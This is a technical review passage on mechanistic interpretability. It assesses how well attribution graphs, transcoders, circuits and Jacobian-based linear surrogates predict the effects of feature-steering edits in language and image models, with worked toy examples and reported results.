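These are favourable cases. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which guards against fitting the interpretation to the results. But they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

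### How well influence predicts effects

To get beyond selected cases, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects with a score they call influence. The score counts indirect routes through the graph as well as direct edges. They take the absolute size of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, put the results in a matrix A, and add up the paths of every length:

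B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and each entry of B gives the influence of one node on another. If feature P supplies 60% of the input to Q, and Q supplies 50% of the input to R, then P's influence on R through Q is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If P also supplies 10% of R's input directly, its influence on R rises to 0.4.

They first measured how far removing a feature shifted the next-token probabilities, then correlated the shift with three possible predictors. Influence predicted it best, followed by the weight of the direct edge to the output, and then the size of the feature's activation. This matters for steering because people choosing SAE features often rank them by activation alone, which was the weakest predictor here.

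In a second comparison, also averaged over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues looked at pairs of features. They removed the earlier feature, recorded the relative change in the later one, and found that this change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with influence. Spearman correlation compares rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation, so the graph orders effects fairly well. This doesn't show that the graph predicts their size, because the ranking would be just as good if every real effect were a tenth of what the graph implied. The test also ignores direction, since influence has no sign and they took the absolute value of the measured change. The influence score is therefore useful for shortlisting features to edit, but choosing how strongly to edit them requires a prediction of size, which this test doesn't check.

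### What the set-up guarantees

Part of the agreement between graph and experiment comes from the method. Constrained patching writes the same decoder vectors into the residual stream that are used to calculate the graph's edges, so direct effects of one feature on another are nearly certain to appear. When attention is frozen and the edit extends to the target feature's layer, a direct effect is guaranteed.

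A variation on the two-layer example shows how this can hide a mistake. Suppose the layer-2 MLP computes its output of 1 from the word itself and ignores what layer 1 wrote. The CLT with one feature still reproduces both outputs on ordinary text, and it still predicts a total of 4 when the feature doubles. If the experimenter edits both layers, the total is 4 because the experimenter has set both outputs. If the experimenter edits only layer 1, the layer-2 MLP still writes 1 and the total is 3. This reveals the mistake, because an edit can test the graph only on the part of the network that comes after it.

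The informative tests are therefore those of knock-on effects. If a graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. The informative result is whether C and the word's probability also fall. In the 0.72 test, each edit covered the source's layer and the next two, and some of the later features were inside that range, where direct effects are guaranteed. The correlation could be lower for features beyond it. A separate measurement found that accuracy falls as the edit passes through more layers. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, since these don't depend on how anyone defines or reads the features.

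The choice of the last edited layer also favours the graph. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues tried a range of last layers for each group and reported the one that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a mechanism exists, but it's a generous test of planning because the experimenter chooses the edit after seeing the results.

A graph offers some guidance on choosing the layer. The "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mostly through groups that read at layer 13 and later. An edit whose range extends past layer 13 starts to overwrite the consequences it is meant to cause, so it should weaken as the range extends further. An experimenter could write down this prediction before running the edit, then check it.

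The third limitation is that attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues keep the unedited attention patterns in both the graph and the perturbed runs of the original network, so the two would still agree if an edit would otherwise have redirected attention. In real steering, attention can change in response to the edit. How much this matters varies with the behaviour. It may matter little for steering refusals, because Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering* that freezing all attention scores reduced performance by only 8.83% across three model families.

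### Why the edits have to be so large

Zeroing the features that a graph identifies as behind an answer often doesn't change the answer, though it should if the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output meaningfully. When they added a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often used activations well above its normal range. They describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

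An intervention can require a negative factor even when the graph is correct. Suppose the top token's logit is 5 points above its nearest rival's, and a feature group contributes 3 of those points. Setting the group to zero leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. Multiplying the group by −1 removes 6 points, so the rival wins. An experimenter with accurate edge weights could predict this. But responses can also be weaker than the edges imply, for several possible reasons.

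Constrained patching produces only part of a feature's effect. An edit that stops at layer 5 doesn't change what the feature writes from layer 6 onwards. Extending the edit to the last layer wouldn't help, because fixing every MLP output would prevent the network from responding to the edit.

The group may also be incomplete, because several features often share a role and whoever assembles the group can miss some of them. In the acronym case, the "say _A" group has one feature while "say D_" has six, and "say _A" affects the output only indirectly, through "say DA_". Reversing the "say _A" group at a factor of −1 barely changed the score for "DAG", and the effect became visible at −5. The reconstruction error may also carry some of the same information, which the edit would leave unchanged because it changes only what the CLT has captured.

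The last candidate is compensation by other components, often called self-repair. Components that were inactive in the original run can become active after the edit and push the result back towards its old value. For example, a second feature might also promote "DAG" but stay just below its threshold because the first one suppresses it. Removing the first feature would let the second become active, so the output would hardly change. The second feature would be missing from the graph, which omits inactive features.

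If the edit reaches only half the relevant signal, doubling its strength may make up the shortfall. Compensation is harder to plan for, because it can set in at one strength and fail at another. Recording which features become active after the edit would help distinguish the two explanations.

Large factors also weaken the test. Setting a feature to zero changes it by the size of its activation. Multiplying it by −5 changes it by six times as much, which takes the network much further from the unedited run, where the graph is exact. A successful edit at −5 shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature has the role shown in the graph at its normal strength.

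### Correcting a reasoning step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used computational graphs to find and repair faulty steps in arithmetic. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, computed a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning, and trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the graph's statistics, such as the number of active features and their influence. They then used the classifier's most informative statistics to trace a flagged error to a feature.

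Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied too early (7 × 14 = 98) and finished with 105. The graph showed a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set it to zero and resumed from before the mistake, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second example, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model had subtracted 41 from −1 to get −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led the model to compute −1 × 41 = −41.

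The edits are more modest than many others, since the first only multiplied a feature by zero, but two repaired examples are weak evidence for planning interventions. Zhao and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of errors and no comparison with other features, so it's unclear how often the same edit would repair a mistake or spoil a correct step. The first feature is also in the last layer, where it can affect the next token's score only directly, so editing it doesn't test the longer paths of a graph. It's also unclear whether the edits were tested on the original network. Zhao and colleagues describe running their analysis on the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. If the edits were made there too, the corrections show that the replacement model responds to edits of its own features.

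### Choosing features before testing them

A more direct test of planning is to forecast an edit's effect before running it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a small test of this kind from May. Two features in a language model both respond to text about green and promote green-related words, but when the model has to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes the answer to red and suppressing the second has no effect. The first feature connects downstream to features that name colours, including one for saying "green", while the second connects to features for writing colour codes. When the model is asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

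To see whether this generalizes, Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. The score is the position of the right feature, scaled so that 0 is always first and 1 always last; random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature directly promotes improved it to 0.355. In a group of five, 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third place on average, while chance would put it third. Surrogate weights evidently carry some information about which edits will work, but not enough to replace the experiment. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

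### Planned edits in an image generator

The largest set of intervention tests comes from image generation. *DifFRACT*, published in June 2026, edits features in FLUX.1 [schnell] and evaluates the finished image. It replaces only the MLP that contains an edited feature with its transcoder. Attention can still respond to the edit, and the effect has to pass through 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover, so these tests avoid two of the weaknesses described above.

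The main experiment concerns objects whose usual colour overrides the one in the prompt. When asked for a white stop sign, the model tends to draw a red one. The graph of a "red" feature traces part of its activation to features for objects that are typically red. On eight prompts, with 30 random seeds each, *DifFRACT* compares suppressing the "red" feature alone with suppressing it and three other features, chosen either from the graph or by rules that use only activations. An annotator labelled the images without knowing which edit had produced them.

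| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

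The intervention chosen from the graph clearly beats intervening on the "red" feature alone. It destroys fewer objects than the best activation-based rule, but the difference of 5.4 percentage points in producing the right colour isn't statistically significant. It destroyed the object in about 33 of 240 images, and 30 of those came from the prompt for a blue strawberry, which failed on every seed, presumably because redness is a large part of what makes a strawberry recognizable. Nothing in the graph indicated this failure, which a planner would want to know about in advance.

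With the same prompts on two other image models, the graph's lead over this rule was larger, at 81.9% to 62.7% on FLUX.1 [dev] and 65.7% to 41.4% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These figures count only images that had shown the unwanted colour before the edit, and an AI model was the only judge.

The comparison with SAE steering is indirect. An SAE user could apply the activation-based rules, but these rules choose from the same transcoder features, and *DifFRACT* tested no separate SAE steering method. It also fixed the factor at −80 for every method, although some might have worked better at another strength.

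Two further experiments give evidence on whether a graph can suggest edits that activation rankings would miss. In one, the graph for a "cat" feature contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses the cat features. On prompts for a dog, reversing this feature alone produced a cat in 0 of 36 images, suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in 1, and doing both produced a cat in 13. The combined edit used lower strengths than the single edits, so stronger editing can't explain the gain, but the difference in strengths also means that the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the suppressing feature.

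The other experiment includes a control that the language-model cases mostly lack. From the graph of a feature for reflections, *DifFRACT* picked an earlier feature as a more precise target. Suppressing the earlier feature left the water or mirror intact in 38 of the 44 images where the reflection vanished or faded, compared with 18 of 48 for the original feature. Suppressing two features from the same layer that ranked far lower in the graph, at the same factor of −30, left all 85 test images unchanged. Evidently, neither an arbitrary edit of that strength nor replacing the MLP with a transcoder disturbs the picture by itself.

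## How a surrogate can match outputs through the wrong mechanism

Many different functions can fit a surrogate's training data equally well, as in the earlier example of two activations that are always equal on ordinary prompts. A low prediction error therefore doesn't show which function the surrogate has learned.

### Why a good fit leaves the mechanism open

The functions |x| and x² are equal at −1, 0 and 1, so data with only those three inputs can't distinguish them. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and 2, and their values at x = 3 are 3 and 9.

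Persistent excitation rules out this problem for linear models. Without it, some nonzero set of weights makes the weighted sum of the input's recent values zero at every step, so adding those weights to a fitted model doesn't change its predictions on that input. For example, under a constant voltage u, the models y_k = u_k, y_k = u_{k−1} and y_k = 5u_k − 4u_{k−1} fit equally well, but they disagree as soon as the voltage changes. Persistent excitation isn't enough for nonlinear functions. A random sequence of −1, 0 and 1 is persistently exciting, but it can't distinguish |x| from x² because the two functions are equal at all three values.

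Even data that cover every possible input may not identify the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that every candidate explanation could be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed an intervention test without error. That test swaps in values from other inputs, but steering can push activations to values that no input produces.

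Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people manipulate it. This standard suits steering. If two surrogates predict the same response to every edit under consideration, the planner can use either.

Pretrained language models show similar ambiguities. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero cut the correct answer's lead on capital-city questions by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model depends on a nearly constant signal from the selected neurons, not on information they hold about particular capitals. Giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations barely vary from question to question. For the same reason, ordinary questions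 don't reveal that the model depends on this signal.

Yavuz also changed models' answers to two-step riddles by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question. Among the riddles where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 were each enough to change the preferred answer in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another, and 7 of 8 for a third. Finding one group of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't rule out other groups that could also change it.

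### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal and avowedly preliminary note from Anthropic, shows a transcoder learning the wrong mechanism. The network it has to imitate computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = −0.6, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. When trained on this data, the transcoder learns almost exactly these two units for each entry.

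Olah then made one input recur, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds the following to its output:

p · ReLU(k(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

The numbers k and b are learned. The feature responds to the input p and outputs p, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The network processes p like any other input, so nothing in the network corresponds to this feature.

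The sparsity penalty still favors the datapoint feature. On p, the correct solution needs three active features, but the datapoint feature can produce the output by itself. Olah's tanh penalty, like the CLT's, roughly counts active features, so the penalty on p falls by about two thirds. It falls this much only if the three ordinary features are off when p appears, and Olah found that they had rotated so that they were. The reduction applies every time p recurs, which explains why memorization depended on the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the penalty.

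To see what happens near p, suppose the ordinary features stay off, and let k = 1 and b = 2 for easy arithmetic.

| First three inputs | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| 1.5, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| 0.8, 1.2, 1 | 0.8, 1.2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Near p, the transcoder wrongly predicts that changing the first input changes all three outputs, and that raising one input while lowering another by the same amount has no effect. Farther from p, on an input such as (0.8, 0, 0), the datapoint feature is off and the ordinary features produce the output instead. The average error on the training data can therefore stay low even though the transcoder badly mispredicts the effects of edits near p.

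The data also contained inputs that varied the three entries separately, so poor excitation isn't the whole explanation. Without the repetition, the transcoder found the right mechanism. The repetition and the penalty together favored a wrong one. A datapoint feature can be correct, though, because language models memorize some text and a transcoder should reproduce that memorization.

### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

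At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three entries is the identity matrix, since each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's Jacobian, with k = 1, has a 1 in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing it in full for every training input would be extremely expensive. But up to a constant factor it equals the average, over random vectors v, of

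‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

Jv is the response to a small edit in direction v, so each training step tries a random small edit on both the network and the transcoder and penalizes any difference in their responses. This supplies excitation around p that the original data lacked. It takes little compute with backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives during training, though Olah gives no figure for the added training time.

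In the toy model, the extra penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the repair was incomplete because the ordinary features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder can also exploit the penalty through features with large weights and very negative biases. These features add steep slopes but are barely active, so a penalty on total activation has little effect on them. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

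Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large response for that feature and nine small ones for the rest. Someone explaining the feature can reasonably ignore the nine small responses, but they are harder to ignore in steering, because an edit along one of those directions will produce the corresponding response in the real network.

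Comparing Jacobians is also a way to check transcoders trained on language models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones. The match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. One built-in limitation is that a transcoder can respond in only as many independent directions as it has active features. Their alternative, which replaces each feature with a small matrix that switches on under a learned condition, matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units.

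Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the mismatch in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Features that closely copy a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Most features that reappeared after retraining from a different random start were also neuron copies. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. Many more should have reappeared if the training data and loss had determined the mechanism.

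The figure of 0.3 covers tiny edits in every direction, including many that nobody would choose, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a planned edit. It also doesn't show that SAEs would do better. In a network built so that the true MLP computation is known, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that a transcoder's vectors were closer to the true ones than an SAE's were. Their average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher.

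Another remedy is to train the surrogate on a whole neighbourhood of each input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) took the activations produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, along with all the points between those activations, and computed a guaranteed upper bound on the surrogate's error over that set. In GPT-2, both the bound and the largest errors they could find grew in later layers. Fine-tuning an SAE at layer 6 to reduce its error over such sets lowered the bound by about 90%. But an SAE has an easier task than a transcoder, and a steering edit may move activations outside the region that synonyms cover.

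### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder must predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input, which limits how it can go wrong. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained because its early features also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., ICML 2026) shows how this can let a CLT bypass a step of the computation.

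The original network in their example has two MLPs with weights set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP computes four intermediate values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second MLP combines them:

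i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both sums are 1. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both MLPs' outputs perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table from a, b, c and d directly to all the outputs, including i. A per-layer transcoder on the same network learned the second step correctly.

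Suppose an experimenter flips the signal for a XOR b between the two MLPs, changing e + f from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The real second MLP receives the edited signal. The CLT has already computed i from the original inputs, so its prediction stays the same as long as its second-layer features remain off. Each row below represents four of the 16 inputs.

| a XOR b | c XOR d | i before the edit | Real i after the edit | CLT's i after the edit |
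|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True | True | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The CLT is right on all 16 inputs before the edit and wrong on eight after it. A planner relying on it would conclude that the intermediate signal doesn't affect the answer and overlook an edit that works. More unedited runs couldn't correct this error, because only an edit can change the intermediate values independently of a, b, c and d.

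The penalty favours the shortcut because it increases with the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write one such vector would have a total length of 4. Using one feature across several layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than activating a new feature at each layer, even when the real network computes something new at each one.

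### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a matched setup had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the most probable token came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders every layer contributed about equally. The Gemma comparison used transcoders from separate releases, so other differences in training may explain part of the contrast. CLTs are also designed to merge repeated features, and this merging can look just like a skipped step.

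In the most specific case, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The graph from the per-layer transcoders combines features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Reversing the verb features at a modest strength changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no counterpart to these features and looked like pure memorization. Either graph could be the better account of how the model recalls the licence, but nothing in the CLT's graph suggested that the edit would work.

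In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that an unfaithful surrogate matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader asked to see inputs on which the CLT and the original network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. Lange welcomed the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still use different steps.

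Two methods of multiplying can agree on every input and still respond differently to an edit. Adding 3 four times produces the running totals 3, 6, 9 and 12. Changing the 6 to 7 partway through makes the result 13, but a method that looks up 3 × 4 in a table has no running total to change. The difference in mechanism therefore matters for steering, even to someone who cares only about predictions.

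A second reader asked whether the circuit mattered if a one-step CLT could solve the task exactly, and suggested that the licence case might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-step account can't be faithful, and that the loss encourages CLTs to miss features of this kind. The toy model supports that answer, but the single licence case can't show how often CLTs miss such features. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some independent support. They examined two open CLTs and found that features which write more to later layers tend to align less with any single neuron, though they call this finding preliminary.

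Lange and colleagues think the most promising approach is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the √4 reduction in the penalty. They hadn't tested this, but a third reader had tried something similar on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A surrogate can also be part of the original network. Researchers pick out a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they think performs a task, and replace the outputs of all other components with average values or values from another prompt. If the circuit still gives the right answers, they usually take this as support for their explanation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such circuits also give the model's wrong answers.

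The main task uses sentences like "Tom and Ana went to the shop, and Tom gave a bone to", where the right continuation is "Ana". GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table shows how often four circuits picked the same name as the model when average values replaced everything outside the circuit. Researchers built the first circuit by hand, and automated methods found the others.

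| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit gives the correct name on most of the prompts the model gets wrong, but because these mistakes are rare, it still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. This is a serious defect in a surrogate for steering, since people often steer a model to correct its mistakes, and they can't use the surrogate to plan corrections for mistakes it doesn't reproduce. The automated methods tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including on prompts it got wrong, but this better training target alone didn't solve the problem.

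Circuits may reproduce a model's mistakes less often than its correct answers because the model chooses wrong answers by smaller margins, so small differences between circuit and model can easily reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. Several gaps shrank on multiple-choice science questions, but gaps remained in every circuit they tested on the name task. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as an EAP-IG circuit that reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct choices on a task about completing Python documentation.

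When one automated search gave mistakes half the total weight, agreement on them rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Restoring missing parts worked better. Zhang and colleagues added selected attention-head outputs to the manual circuit, at 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, it reproduced at most 41.3% of mistakes.

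Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would have carried for the word "snack", the circuit again gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where restoring heads had made it reproduce the model's mistake. The object doesn't affect who receives it, which may be why a circuit chosen to explain correct answers left those heads out.

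## Linear models fitted around a single prompt

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs and still have the wrong slopes, as in Olah's toy model. One way to avoid this, for anyone with the weights, is to run a prompt through the network, compute every layer's Jacobian, and use those matrices as the surrogate, without training anything. The surrogate's predictions are exact for that prompt and a vanishingly small edit. Errors appear when the edit is large enough to be useful, or when someone shrinks the matrices to make them manageable.

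### Following one path through the layers

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, sets out the procedure for an ordinary feed-forward network. Run the network on one input and record what every neuron receives. At each layer ℓ, find the slope of the activation function at each recorded value, and put these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_ℓ. If W_ℓ is the layer's weight matrix, the layer's Jacobian is

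J_ℓ = D_ℓ W_ℓ

Multiplying these matrices together estimates how a small edit changes the network's output. A ReLU neuron that is off has slope zero, so the linear model predicts that the edit has no effect through that neuron, even if a slightly larger edit would switch it on.

The same weights give different Jacobians on different inputs. Suppose a network has two layers, each of which squares a single number. An input of 1 stays at 1, with slopes of 2 and 2 and a product of 4. An input of 2 becomes 4 and then 16, with slopes of 4 and 8 and a product of 32. If we raise each input by 0.01, the products predict output changes of 0.04 and 0.32, and the true changes are 0.0406 and 0.3224.

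A transformer layer adds its results to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of the attention and MLP outputs. The attention derivatives include changes in the attention weights, so a local linear model can predict how a small edit redirects attention, which the local replacement model cannot do.

### Avoiding the full matrices

The Jacobians are large, especially for video generators. GPT-2-large has activations with 1,280 entries, so one layer's Jacobian for the last token has about 1.6 million entries, and each prompt needs one for each of the 36 layers. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* that a 41-frame clip in Wan 2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model, has about 88 million activation entries at each layer, so a single full Jacobian would take up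 more than 30 petabytes.

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) computes Jv, the result of applying the Jacobian J to a particular vector v, without forming the whole matrix. The software runs the layer once, updating both the activation and its rate of change in direction v at each operation. This takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs.

Finite differences give nearly the same result using only ordinary runs:

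Jv ≈ [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h

The function y = u + 0.01u³ has a slope of 4 at u = 10. Stepping both up and down by h = 1 gives an estimate of 4.01. Stepping only up gives 4.31, because the effects of curvature on the two sides no longer cancel. A smaller step is more accurate until rounding errors in the two outputs become as large as the difference between them.

If the experimenter cares about a single number at the end, such as the difference between two logits, backpropagation is cheaper still. One backward pass gives the gradient of that number with respect to the activation at every layer and token. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, use this as a surrogate for GPT-2-style models. With a the gradient at one site, J a direction (here a vector, not a Jacobian) and ε the size of the edit, the prediction is

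change in output ≈ ε (a · J)

One gradient gives a linear prediction for the effect of an edit in any direction at its site. On prompts such as "The capital of Spain is", with the lead of "Madrid" over "London" as the output, these predictions broadly matched the measured effects of small edits. At some sites, the response followed the predicted line over the whole range of edit sizes, while at others it deviated strongly from it.

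But a gradient doesn't describe what happens between the edit and the output. To follow an edit from layer to layer without full Jacobians, the experimenter needs a smaller description of the state. Choosing a few directions that matter for the edit and tracking only those works better than deleting small matrix entries. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez examined Jacobians running from the first layer to a late one and found the squared size spread over many entries, so deletion isn't promising.

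### A surrogate with 32 dimensions

Nettasinghe and Joseph take this approach in their study of GPT-2, which is the closest match so far to textbook system identification. They freeze every token but the last, which introduces no error for their edits. GPT-2 is causal, meaning that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so editing the last token can't change the others during the same pass. The assumption that the other tokens stay fixed would fail if a steering vector were added at every token, as is common, and in later passes, when the model processes its own edited output.

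At each layer ℓ, the concept direction v_ℓ is a difference-in-means steering vector for two classes of prompt, such as toxic and harmless comments, scaled to length 1. The steering input u_ℓ is a number that multiplies this direction. If A_ℓ is the layer's Jacobian on the current prompt and δx_ℓ is the change that has already arrived from earlier edits, then

δx_{ℓ+1} ≈ A_ℓ (δx_ℓ + v_ℓ u_ℓ)

Nettasinghe and Joseph shrink this model by choosing 32 perpendicular directions at each layer as the columns of a matrix P_ℓ. The first column is the concept direction, and the other 31 come from a Krylov construction, a standard way of finding where a linear system can carry a given vector. For a single matrix A and a starting vector b, the construction computes b, Ab, A²b and so on, and keeps the directions these vectors span. In a network the matrix changes at every layer, so the basis at layer 20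 is built from the concept vector injected at layer 19 and carried forward one layer, the one injected at layer 18 and carried forward two, and so on. They compute these vectors with Jacobians averaged over 128 prompts, remove the part along the concept direction, and make what remains perpendicular to one another.

Each prompt then gets its own small matrices:

Ā_ℓ = P_{ℓ+1}ᵀ A_ℓ P_ℓ

B̄_ℓ = P_{ℓ+1}ᵀ A_ℓ v_ℓ

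Ā_ℓ is a 32 × 32 matrix that maps the reduced state forward by one layer. B̄_ℓ gives the state that results from one unit of steering at layer ℓ. Computing both takes only 32 JVPs per layer, since v_ℓ is already the first column of P_ℓ. The code uses finite differences with a step of 0.002 when JVPs are unavailable.

The output is the concept score, the component of the final activation along the concept direction there. In reduced coordinates this is simply the first of the 32 numbers. The predicted gain of steering at layer k is therefore the first entry of

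Ā_{L−1} ⋯ Ā_{k+2} Ā_{k+1} B̄_k

where L is the final depth.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates why the surrogate needs more than the concept direction. Suppose one unit of steering reaches the next layer as 0.5 units along the concept direction and 1.0 along another direction. The layer after that multiplies the concept part by 0.8 and converts 0.6 of the other part into the concept direction. The final score rises by 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.0. A surrogate that tracked only the concept direction would predict a rise of 0.4.

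Nettasinghe and Joseph compute a gain curve for each prompt, then average the curves. The order matters because the average of products differs from the product of averages. For the two inputs to the squaring network above, the average of the products is (4 + 32)/2 = 18, but the product of the average slopes is 3 × 5 = 15.

Reducing 1,280 dimensions to 32 discards less than the numbers suggest, because steering along one direction per layer has first-order effects in only a few dimensions on any one prompt. Each earlier layer adds at most one direction, so the effects of all possible single-layer edits span at most 36 dimensions at the end of a 36-layer network, and at most 12 in the 12-layer GPT-2. The hard part is finding a basis that holds those directions for many prompts at once, because each prompt has its own Jacobians. This fits the finding that the Krylov basis predicted better than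 one filled up with random directions, and that accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

### Predicted and measured gains

The comparison covers ten classification tasks. Four concern sentiment in reviews, and the other six concern yes-or-no questions, whether one sentence follows from another, toxicity, irony, hate speech and offensive language. For each task, Nettasinghe and Joseph used edits of 0.1 times the concept direction to measure the real gain at every layer on held-out prompts. They then correlated the measured gains across layers with the predicted ones.

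| Model | Layers | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

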